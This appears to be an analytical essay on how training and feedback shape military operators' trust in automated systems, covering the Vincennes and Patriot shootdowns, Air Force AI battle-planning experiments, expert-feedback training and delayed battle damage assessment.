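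Pooled figures can mislead as well. If 30 analysts all see the aid mislabel the same photograph, that counts as 30 tests of human judgment but only one error by the aid. Results from an old model may not apply to its replacement. A general warning or an overall error rate may also have little effect on soldiers' decisions, as the spacecraft and age-guessing experiments suggested. With a more specific figure, such as one error in eight for vehicles under netting, soldiers would at least know which cases to check. Researchers could test whether the figure changes soldiers' decisions by giving it to some units and not others.

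The Navy did something similar with its missiles. Angevine reports that pre-war tests predicted that the radar-guided Sparrow would hit 71% of the time. In the first four years of air combat over North Vietnam, American crews fired about 330 Sparrows and made about 27 kills. Almost all the tests had used drones that flew at high altitude without manoeuvring. A crew that met one or two MiGs in a tour could hardly have worked out the true rate from its own experience. The Navy investigated its missiles from the factory to the cockpit, and by 1968 it knew that the Sparrow was unreliable. Topgun instructors urged crews to use the Sidewinder instead. In 1972 and January 1973, the Navy made 23 of its 24 kills with the Sidewinder, while the Air Force made 30 of its 48 with the Sparrow. According to one Air Force general, the service's crews still thought the Sparrow was the better missile.

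## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns: what training had led crews to expect

The Navy overrated the Sparrow because it had tested the missile against easy targets. Air-defence crews can make a similar mistake if the mix of aircraft in their training differs from the mix they will meet. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The Vincennes crew misreported correct data from their computer, whereas the Patriot crews believed computers that were wrong.

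### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with fighters, and headed towards the ship. It did not answer repeated radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

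The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets by radar and guides missiles to them. Aegis also recorded its data, so investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare it with what the crew had said. Their findings appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
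|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending just before the ship fired |
| Speed | Rising gradually to about 385 knots | Rising, and given afterwards as 445 knots |
| Transponder code | The one its control tower had assigned | One that Iranian F-14 fighters had used |
| Course | Inside its airway, about 3 miles off the centre line | Veering into an attack |
| Type of aircraft | No information | F-14 |

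The F-14 code probably came from another aircraft. An operator read transponders by sending a radio query to a chosen area, and that area did not follow the target unless the operator moved it. Fogarty concluded that the operator had kept the area over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the query.

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, though it is often claimed that it did and that the crew overruled it. Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the crew rejected a correct identification, comes close to this claim. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large one from a small one, so the crew supplied the labels. Standing orders required them to mark anything coming from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy", and one of them then tagged the track as an F-14 on a large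 screen. Aegis did have the correct height, speed and code, and Fogarty thought that Captain W. C. Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Rogers would have faced much the same choice without them, because an attacker could send a civilian code or hide in an airway, and a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have struck the ship. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the false report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crist seems to have the better case. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off, so he had apparently not made up his mind. The reports of a dive came in the 20 to 30 seconds before he decided.

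The Vincennes shootdown is a poor example of either automation bias or algorithm aversion, because Aegis made no recommendation for the crew to accept or override. The officers accepted one another's reports, and nobody checked them against the display.

### A story that the data did not fit

The petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was diving, although his console showed it climbing. After the hearings, a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist tried to explain this. Fogarty drew on their work when he suggested that "scenario fulfillment" may have played a major role. In scenario fulfillment, a person who is convinced of one story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it.

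He also offered a simpler explanation: the petty officer had read out the range and others took it for the altitude, or he had mixed up the two numbers. This is plausible because the aircraft was at 12,370 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away, so a falling count of miles could easily have been mistaken for a falling count of thousands of feet. Three other crew members believed that the aircraft was descending, but they may have got the idea from the petty officer.

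Whichever explanation is right, the crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and its fighters had taken off during a sea battle in April. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

The crew also had reasons to expect an airliner. The investigators listed ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day, although several look like legs of the same journey, while F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. But the fleet's own experience suggested a fighter. In the month before the accident, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. They challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times and airliners only twice, though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area every week. Ships presumably challenged aircraft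 that already looked threatening, so the challenges were not a representative sample of air traffic. A sailor who learned from them would have concluded, correctly, that challenged aircraft were nearly always military.

A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew took it for an airliner, so a better reading of the data was possible. But the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying toward it, so the difference between the two ships' judgments is weak evidence about their crews' training.

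### Practice that rewarded a different skill

The Vincennes had the Navy's top ratings for training. Its crew had practised against missile attacks, fast patrol boats and terrorist aircraft, but the ship left for the Gulf on short notice and missed two further exercises.

In May 1988, off the Philippines, 17 American aircraft played the attackers in a mock strike on the Vincennes. The crew had to pick them out from many other aircraft, including the normal traffic around a nearby air base. They told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, an encrypted signal that American military aircraft send to identify themselves. In the Gulf, the crew had to tell Iranian fighters from Iranian airliners, and neither would send that signal. This resembles Hogarth's case E, in which the learning and target settings only partly overlap. More exercises of the same kind would have made the crew quicker without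 teaching them to tell the two kinds of Iranian aircraft apart.

The crew got prompt feedback in a critique with the pilots the next day. They reconstructed the battle using information from the ship's large screens, but those screens could not show changes in altitude, which the crew later misread.

The drills may also have taught the officers to trust one another too much. Rogers had moved responsibility for the air picture to an experienced officer who sat beside him, leaving a less experienced one at the usual post. Crist considered this a sound decision and wrote that nothing in the drills would have warned Rogers that it removed a check. The experienced officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. If his colleagues' reports had been right in every drill, accurate feedback would have taught him to rely on people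 rather than data.

Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained but recommended that the Navy practise with airliners present. For example, some target drones could fly like airliners and transmit the proper codes, while others nearby posed as attackers. Crews would then have to tell them apart by height and behaviour, because Mode IV would not help.

### What the crew remembered

The first accounts of the shootdown were also wrong. The Vincennes reported that it had destroyed an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The recordings showed that it was neither diving nor outside its corridor. Fogarty traced the 7,800-foot figure to 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling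 into the sea.

An after-action review that relied on the crew's memories instead of a log would have confirmed the attack they had expected.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that after the inquiry, the Pentagon promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Fogarty had asked for research on stress, and Crist suggested measuring how people cope with overload in simulated battles. The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, which began in 1990, worked on both team training and displays. Such training may help a crew keep checking its instruments under pressure, but the crew would still need to practise with both airliners and fighters to learn which readings distinguish them.

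### Trained to trust the system

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. It also has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage every step.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems. He writes that engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, which was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it can confuse missiles with aircraft. Soldiers described close calls with friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War, but Patriot did not shoot any down, and the Army came home with more confidence in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning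 against this confidence, but says it had no effect.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. The system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*.

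To prevent another such accident, Patriot units then began keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. This precaution made a different kind of accident possible. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found an F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot it under pressure.

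Hawley found that the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and instructors judged crews by whether they carried out the procedure correctly. Such drills give trainees quick, clear and frequent feedback, and they are a reasonable way to teach a procedure. But a crew that follows the procedure passes whether it fires at a real missile or a false target.

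The Defense Science Board (2005) also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought this training suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war in which Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

The two wrongful shootdowns came to about one for every 20,500 sorties, which makes the system seem almost perfect. But Patriots made only 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. A hypothetical exercise with the same error rate per friendly flight shows how different this could look to a crew in training:

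| | Exercise | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles engaged | 100 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 400 | 41,000 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down | 0.02 on average | 2 |
| Share of engagements against real missiles | 99.98% | 82% |

A crew would need to take part in about 51 such exercises to see one wrongful engagement, on average. By then it would have shot down 5,100 missiles and have excellent reason to trust the system.

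The calculation is rough because the F/A-18 accident began with interference rather than a misread aircraft. It also counts only the shots crews took. If crews caught other false alarms and held fire, the system was wrong more often than the 11 engagements suggest.

### What exercises had already revealed

Exercises had included some friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board notes that Mode IV, the same kind of signal the Vincennes had relied on in practice, had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The Board was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. Hawley adds that operational tests after 1991 had produced some of the same kinds of incident that later occurred in the war.

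The Army therefore had evidence of the danger, but the crews did not learn of it from their drills. Neither account gives the number of drills in which the system mislabelled a friendly aircraft. The Army added such incidents to its training after 2003, which suggests that crews had seen few of them before. The crews' training was close to Hogarth's case C, because it left out errors they would meet in war.

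### Was training really to blame?

Aviation Safety Network lists eight contributory factors from the British board of inquiry into the Tornado accident, and crew training was only part of one of them. The others included the aircraft's faulty transponder, the routes that controllers had set for aircraft, and the rules for classifying targets and for opening fire. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) mentions the transponder and both sets of rules, but not training.

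Equipment and rules explain the Tornado shootdown better than training does. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the aircraft's transponder probably lost power while seeming to the Tornado's crew to work normally. The Patriot battery was operating on its own, without its communications suite. A working transponder would probably have saved the aircraft no matter how much the Patriot crew trusted their computer. A more sceptical Patriot crew would still have needed some way to find out that the target was an aircraft, and would have had little time to use it.

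Training matters more in the loss of the F/A-18, where an officer's order to prepare to fire unintentionally caused the system to fire. Practicing that order in automatic mode might have prevented the accident, but so might a design that kept preparing to fire separate from firing. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army taught them to do.

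Design also contributed to the Vincennes accident. The large screens did not show altitude, and the transponder query did not follow its target. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software contributed to the Vincennes and Patriot accidents. It also cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and a tanker. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

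Hawley partly agrees. He complains that the military usually tests a system thoroughly only when it is too late to change the design. Bad design and bad training can also make each other worse. A display that hides a needed reading does more harm when drills never require crews to look for it. Better drills are an expensive way to make up for a display that engineers could fix.

### What changed after the Patriot accidents

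According to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot was not always right. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of later software, crews kept having similar accidents, particularly when events departed from the script.

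Hawley's observation is discouraging, but he gives no figures, so the new training may have reduced mistakes without eliminating them. He had also recommended more extensive changes than the Army made, so he was partly judging how the Army had handled his own advice. Still, his observation fits the spacecraft experiments, in which practice with missed alarms did not protect students from a wrong diagnosis. Crews who rehearse the accidents of 2003 may get better at spotting accidents like those but still miss other kinds.

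After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that campaign. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. Any later drop in the number of friendly aircraft shot down by Patriots could therefore be due to these restrictions as easily as to the training.

Holding fire is also risky. In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Crews who had learned only to doubt the system might have spared the two aircraft but let some of those missiles through. Hawley warns that operators who interfere too much could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases so they learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely, which means training with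 heavy attacks as well as with skies full of friendly aircraft.

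## AI-written battle plans, where no answer key exists

The difficult cases that Hawley wants Patriot crews to practise on have right answers, because a target is either a missile or an aircraft. Armed forces also want AI to write battle plans, which are much harder to mark. Even after the battle, nobody can look up whether attacking from the south at dawn was the best choice. But some parts of a plan have right answers, and for other parts trainers can show trainees what experienced officers would have done.

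### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with those of military staff using traditional methods.

The task in DASH-2, held in July, was to choose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. The tools were extremely fast, but Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of their plans would not have worked. As an example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a plan might use an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* describes the software as about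 as accurate as people, and adds that in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

DASH-3, held in September, covered a wider range of problems, including planning an air strike and protecting a disabled naval vessel (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Six industry teams and one Air Force team tested their tools with American, Canadian and British personnel (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 2026). The people and the AI tools received the same background documents, about 20 pages long.

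| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2: plans produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3: time taken | About 19 minutes | Up to 90% less |
| DASH-3: plans judged "viable and tactically valid" | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% describes people's plans in general. Picking the best of several teams inflates the top score a little through luck. If seven equally good teams had each written 30 plans with a 48% chance of being viable, the best team would have scored about 60% on average. Luck therefore can't explain the 97%, but the best human crew may also have scored well above 48%.

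Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, told Breaking Defense that the problems were meant to take people outside their normal training. One participant had no experience with electronic warfare. People had an hour, worked under pressure with unclassified substitutes for their usual data, and often forgot what they had read. The developers of the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material for their software. The result shows that well-prepared software can beat hurried people on unfamiliar problems. That ability is valuable in a war, but the result does not show how the software would compare with the same people on work they know well.

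### Who decided what was viable?

Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither the article nor Henley names the judges, defines "viable and tactically valid", or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, helped run the experiment, so more detailed records may exist.

The meaning of the 97% depends on the definition. If the judges mainly checked fuel, ranges and routes against the briefing, it means that the best tool made few factual mistakes. This seems quite likely, since Ohlund credited the software with remembering everything. If the judges instead estimated which plans would defeat the enemy, 97% would be more impressive but would depend heavily on their opinions. Hiding each plan's source would then be especially important, because judges who like or dislike AI might mark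 accordingly.

The two articles also don't say whether participants learned which of their own plans had failed or which AI plans they had been right to trust. Henley reports that their trust in the tools rose steadily. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Nguyen may have judged them correctly, but people can come to trust a tool because it is quick and easy to use. In the chatbot experiments, people who never saw the correct answers relied about equally on good and bad advisers.

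If the published figures are right, staff would rarely gain by replacing the best tool's plan with one of their own. The earlier threshold for overriding advice needs one more quantity here, *h*, the share of the staff's own plans that are viable. With *a* as the share of AI plans that are viable, and *w* and *r* as the shares of unviable and viable AI plans that the staff reject, replacing plans beats accepting them all only if

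*w*/*r* > *a*(1 − *h*) / [(1 − *a*)*h*].

With the DASH-3 figures of 97% and 48%, staff would have to reject unviable plans at more than 35 times the rate of viable ones. If only 70% of the AI's plans were viable, 2.5 times would be enough. The formula assumes that the staff's chance of writing a viable plan is the same whichever AI plan they reject, and that all viable plans are equally good. It also ignores the option of repairing a plan, as when an officer spots an infrared weapon assigned to a cloudy target, chooses another weapon and keeps the rest of the plan.

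### Why past accuracy may not be enough

Commanders often decide whether to trust software by its past performance. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Anthony Pfaff, a philosopher and retired colonel at the US Army War College, argues that this works for some outputs and not for others. When software labels a vehicle, he points out, people can in principle check the label and have the model retrained if it is wrong. With a plan or a prediction of enemy intent, nobody can know in advance whether it is right, and people may still disagree afterwards. The best available plan may fail, and one that rested on a meaningless correlation may succeed.

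Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data can help people find the right answer to a puzzle. He thinks mysteries call for a different standard because they have no objectively correct solution.

Pfaff is right that a single result can't show whether a plan was good, but predictions of enemy intent are easier to score than plans. In exercises, trainers can check these predictions against the opposing commander's written plan, although a commander may keep several options open.

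Even for plans, a large number of results can be informative. If one tool's plans win 60% of mock battles and another's win 40%, a single win means little, but 97 battles with each tool would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. No brigade has time for that many battles. A computer simulation can run them, but the reliability of its results depends on how accurately it models the enemy.

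### Can anyone score "fit"?

Pfaff's alternative standard is fit, which applies to the people, software and data as a single system. The system fits if it suits the operational environment well enough to help commanders understand that environment and adapt faster than the enemy. It has to be better than its competitors but doesn't have to be perfect.

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, proposes 13 measures of fit in three groups. Representational fit is about how well the system presents the battlefield. Inferential fit is about whether its explanations are plausible, coherent and useful. Output and adaptive fit is about the quality of the resulting decisions and whether the system improves with feedback. Staff would score all the measures in each decision cycle and watch how they changed. Some would be much easier to score than others:

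| Measure | What the staff would need |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | A list of the real anomalies |
| Plausibility of an explanation | Their own ratings of how well it accounts for the evidence |
| Intelligibility | Their own view of whether the output helped them understand |
| Quality of the decision | The result, and what other plans would have achieved |
| Response to feedback | Records of what changed after earlier results |

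For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that were real with the share of real anomalies that the system caught. This measures reliability, and the staff running an exercise could supply the answers needed to calculate it. For decisions, he concedes that a full assessment is possible only after execution. But he had said that a plan's result could not show whether the plan was good.

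Plausibility and intelligibility depend on users' opinions. If the AI's plans rest on a mistaken view of the enemy that staff share, staff may rate the system highly. Pfaff also wants to measure "cognitive resonance", a term he takes from Putnoki and Orosz for how closely recommendations match a decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A system that always recommended what the commander already wanted would get a perfect score and never correct a mistake. Pfaff warns that judging AI by its agreement with human experience can reinforce people's biases, and the same objection seems to apply to resonance.

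Still, trainers could teach some of the habits that fit depends on. To rate plausibility, for example, staff would list several explanations for the enemy's movements and mark which evidence supports or contradicts each. An instructor could easily check whether they had done this. Researchers could also have two staffs rate the same system separately to see whether their scores agree. But close agreement would not show that systems with higher scores lead to better decisions. To show that, researchers would have to compare the scores with the results of many exercises.

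### Using experts instead of outcomes

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition include clear feedback, but Klein's later work suggests that the feedback need not come from outcomes. Trainees can compare their decisions with those of experienced people who have faced the same situation. This is probably the best reply to the claim that people can't learn to judge plans without an answer key.

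Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe a way to do this without having an expert in the room. Neil Hintze, a New York fire battalion chief, developed the original method to prepare firefighters for unusual emergencies. It works as follows:

1. A panel of experts works through a written scenario. At each decision point, they rank several options and explain their reasons.
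2. The trainer combines their answers, keeping a minority view where the experts disagree.
3. A trainee works through the same scenario, ranking the options and writing down reasons. The options may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to seek.
4. The trainee sees the experts' rankings and reasons.
5. The trainee writes down what the experts noticed that they had missed.

Klein and Borders tested ShadowBox with American Marines and soldiers. The training was about gaining civilians' cooperation, not about AI. In one of the four scenarios, Marines had accidentally fired into a crowd and injured three children. The researchers measured how often a trainee's first choice matched the panel's.

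| Group | Match in first scenario | Match in fourth scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 29 Marines with expert feedback | 46% | 59% |
| 31 Marines without feedback | Not significantly different | 44% |
| 30 Army lieutenants with expert feedback | 48% | 58% |

The training took the Marines about three hours and the lieutenants, who used tablets, an average of 47 minutes. The results are encouraging for such short training, and the comparison among the Marines suggests that practice without feedback did little. Hintze had also found that new fire lieutenants matched the experts better when they received feedback.

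However, each scenario had only three or four decision points, so the difference of 15 percentage points between the Marine groups is about half a decision. All the Marines who received feedback were from Camp Lejeune, and about half of the others were from Camp Pendleton, but Klein and Borders found no significant difference between the sites. The Army trial had no comparison group, and a third of the lieutenants matched the experts less often at the end than at the start. Klein and Borders acknowledge they don't know how matching the experts affects performance on the job.

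### Choosing the experts

The panel for these trials began with eight experts. Klein and Borders dropped five because their answers did not fit the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to try to gain civilians' trust. Dropping them was defensible, because they had long combat experience but little experience of working cooperatively with civilians. But it also changed the answer key. If they had stayed, they could have outvoted the other three, and the same training might have rewarded a more aggressive approach.

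The same problem could arise with AI plans. Officers who distrust AI might write one set of model answers and enthusiasts another, and trainees would appear to improve by learning either. Adding more experts helps only if their mistakes are largely independent. If each expert is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But if all of them learned the same outdated account of how the enemy fights, a larger panel would repeat the error and make it seem more credible.

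In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe an exercise in which Army students planned a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students' proposals nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, but the facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about unprecedented situations. One omission by a system based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is far too little evidence for that, especially since the students made the same omission. The exercise is better evidence that an experienced instructor can catch what both students and AI miss.

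Even excellent planners may not know how a particular AI tends to fail. Their experience of war might help them recognise a poor plan, but they can't learn from it that, for example, a tool often plans as if the same unit were available in two places. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the company that sells the ShadowBox method, offers a "Cognitive Tutorial" on how a system works, its common errors and ways around them. This could help experts as well as trainees, but someone has to discover the errors first, and the tutorial would need revising whenever the model changed.

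To adapt ShadowBox to AI plans, trainers could give the expert panel some practice with the AI tool and a record of its known errors. They could then show the experts each plan without its source and ask whether to accept, amend or reject it, and which assumption to check first. Including plans written by people would show whether the experts were judging the plans or just reacting to AI.

### A rejected plan and a won exercise

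Suppose a brigade must capture a town on the far side of a river. The AI recommends crossing in the north at night. A staff officer rejects the plan and recommends attacking across a southern bridge at dawn. The brigade takes the town, and the officer concludes that rejecting the AI's plan was right.

At least three explanations fit the result. The AI's plan may have been worse. Both plans may have been good, with the AI's somewhat better. Or the officer's plan may have been poor and succeeded because the enemy made a mistake. The table starts with equal probabilities for the three explanations before the battle and uses Bayes' rule to update them after the win. The chances of winning are hypothetical.

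| Explanation | Officer's plan wins | AI's plan would win | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's plan was better | 70% | 40% | 33% | 39% |
| Both were good, but the AI's was better | 70% | 90% | 33% | 39% |
| The officer's plan was poor but lucky | 40% | 70% | 33% | 22% |

The win makes luck less likely, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because the officer's plan had the same chance of winning under both. There is still a 61% chance that the AI had the better plan. But the officer now has a memorable success to recall the next time an AI plan seems wrong.

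The after-action review could do better by starting with why the officer rejected the plan. Suppose the northern crossing was due to begin at 03:30, but the bridging vehicles were due to leave at 01:00 and had to travel 90 kilometres. At 30 kilometres an hour, they would arrive at 04:00, half an hour late. If the officer noticed this, they found a real error, whatever happened in the battle. But the officer could have fixed it by sending the vehicles half an hour earlier, so the error does not show that the southern bridge was the better choice.

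If the officer instead rejected the plan because they expected strong defences in the north, the opposing commander could say whether there were any. So a log of decisions about AI plans, like the one for vehicle labels at the training centres, should also include the officer's reason.

### Marking the parts that have answers

Trainers can divide a plan into parts according to what it would take to check them:

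| Part of the plan | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Distances and travel times | Measure the route and use realistic speeds |
| Fuel and ammunition | Compare the amounts needed with stocks |
| Timings | See whether each unit can arrive before others depend on it |
| Choice of weapon | Compare its limits with the target and the weather |
| Enemy positions and intentions | Ask the opposing side after the exercise |
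| How the enemy would respond to a different plan | Ask the opposing commander, or run a simulation |
| Whether another plan would have been better | Use expert judgment or many simulated battles |
| Whether the objective is worth the losses | No factual check, because this is the commander's judgment |

Staff can check the first four before anyone moves, so an officer can get immediate feedback after either accepting or rejecting the plan. Trainers could plant a fuel shortage in one plan and an impossible timing in another, and leave a third without errors. The checks depend on accurate data. A fuel calculation will be wrong if it assumes good roads and the vehicles have to cross mud.

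People can miss even these errors. Early in a wargame at the Army War College in July 2025, a team asked an AI system for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to realise it was flawed. Even then, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, one of them deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. This is only one anecdote, but a simple check of the plan against the available resources would have exposed the problem at the start.

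Checking plans, however, can use up the time a fast tool saves. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten plans that the DASH-2 software wrote in eight seconds, checking them all takes 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three plans themselves. According to the U.S. Air Force, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. Checking 6,000 at two minutes each would take 200 hours.

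Software could do much of this checking, and developers have good reason to build it into their tools. Officers would then see fewer plans with impossible timings or too little fuel, and a larger share of the remaining errors would be wrong assumptions about the enemy. Trainers should therefore plant those errors too. For example, a plan could assume that the enemy has no reserves in a wood where the opposing commander has placed a tank company.

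## Air strikes: late damage reports and no result for rejected targets

Real operations could give soldiers a large number of recommendations about a real enemy, which exercises do not. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, and 13,000 in the first month. If software had proposed all 13,000 and one in 20 had been wrong, staff would have approved 650 errors. An officer at a training centre might see two errors in a fortnight. Whether anyone could learn from the 650 errors depends on who finds out what the bombs hit, how soon, and whom they tell.

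### Who assesses the damage

Battle damage assessment is a military's estimate of what a strike achieved. American forces do it in three phases. First, analysts judge the physical damage, usually from weapon video, drone footage or satellite pictures. Second, they judge whether the target can still do its job, since a runway with one crater may be usable by evening. Third, they work out how the strike affected the larger system the target belonged to, such as an air-defence network. According to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the Defense Intelligence Agency typically carries out this third phase, and almost always does so straight after a noteworthy strike.

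A damage report may not show whether the recommendation was right. Suppose software labels a warehouse as a missile store, an officer approves the strike, and a bomb flattens the building. An analyst can see from a picture the next day that the warehouse is gone, but may not be able to tell whether it held missiles. The officer hears that the strike succeeded and may take that as evidence that the label was correct.

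The analyst and the officer often work for different organisations, so someone has to send the result back to the officer. The officer will learn little from it unless someone links it to the original recommendation and to what the screen showed at the time. Faster software makes any delay worse, because the officer makes more decisions before the first result arrives. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, brought information to senior commanders in Iran in minutes instead of hours or days.

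### Counting tanks in Kosovo

Results can remain uncertain even after investigators reach the ground. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days over their treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. Its pilots mostly flew above 15,000 feet and had no AI, but like an analyst using a vehicle detector, they had to decide from a distance whether a shape beside a road was a tank.

| | Pilots' claims | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO, September 1999 | Wrecks an Air Force team reportedly found |
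|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 181 | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 317 | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 857 | 450 | 389 | 20 |

With other military vehicles included, NATO's September assessment confirmed 974 of 1,955 claimed hits, or about half. The last column comes from an Air Force report that John Barry and Evan Thomas disclosed in Newsweek in May 2000. Their article, *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, said investigators had searched Kosovo by helicopter and on foot and found evidence for only 58 of 744 strikes that NATO had counted as confirmed during the war.

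NATO and the Pentagon stood by the higher figures. The September count also drew on cockpit video, satellite pictures and witnesses, and officers argued that Yugoslav troops had hauled damaged vehicles away before anyone could inspect them. A damaged tank may also still drive off. These are reasonable points, and they make the number of wrecks only a minimum. But 79 missing tanks is a lot to remove, and the Yugoslavs had also built decoys, including fake guns made of logs and truck wheels. The true number probably lies between the two counts, but that range is wide because one count is more than six times the other.

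A pilot trying to tell tanks from decoys could have learned very little from either count. The September figures came three months after the bombing stopped, and a total does not show which of the pilot's own hits were real. NATO could inspect the sites only because its troops had moved into Kosovo. A force that bombs a country without occupying it usually has to assess the damage from pictures.

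### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

The first findings came quickly. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial American inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, recall. Cohen's sources said that analysts had finished the first two phases of damage assessment within a week. The rest took much longer:

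| Date in 2026 | Days after the strike | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 March | 7 | Analysts have finished the first two phases |
| April | 32 to 61 | An outside officer submits a report to Central Command, which ran the campaign |
| Early July | About 125 | Nobody has ordered the third phase |
| 17 September | 201 | A United Nations mission publishes its investigation |
| 26 November | 271 | The Pentagon has still not released its own findings |

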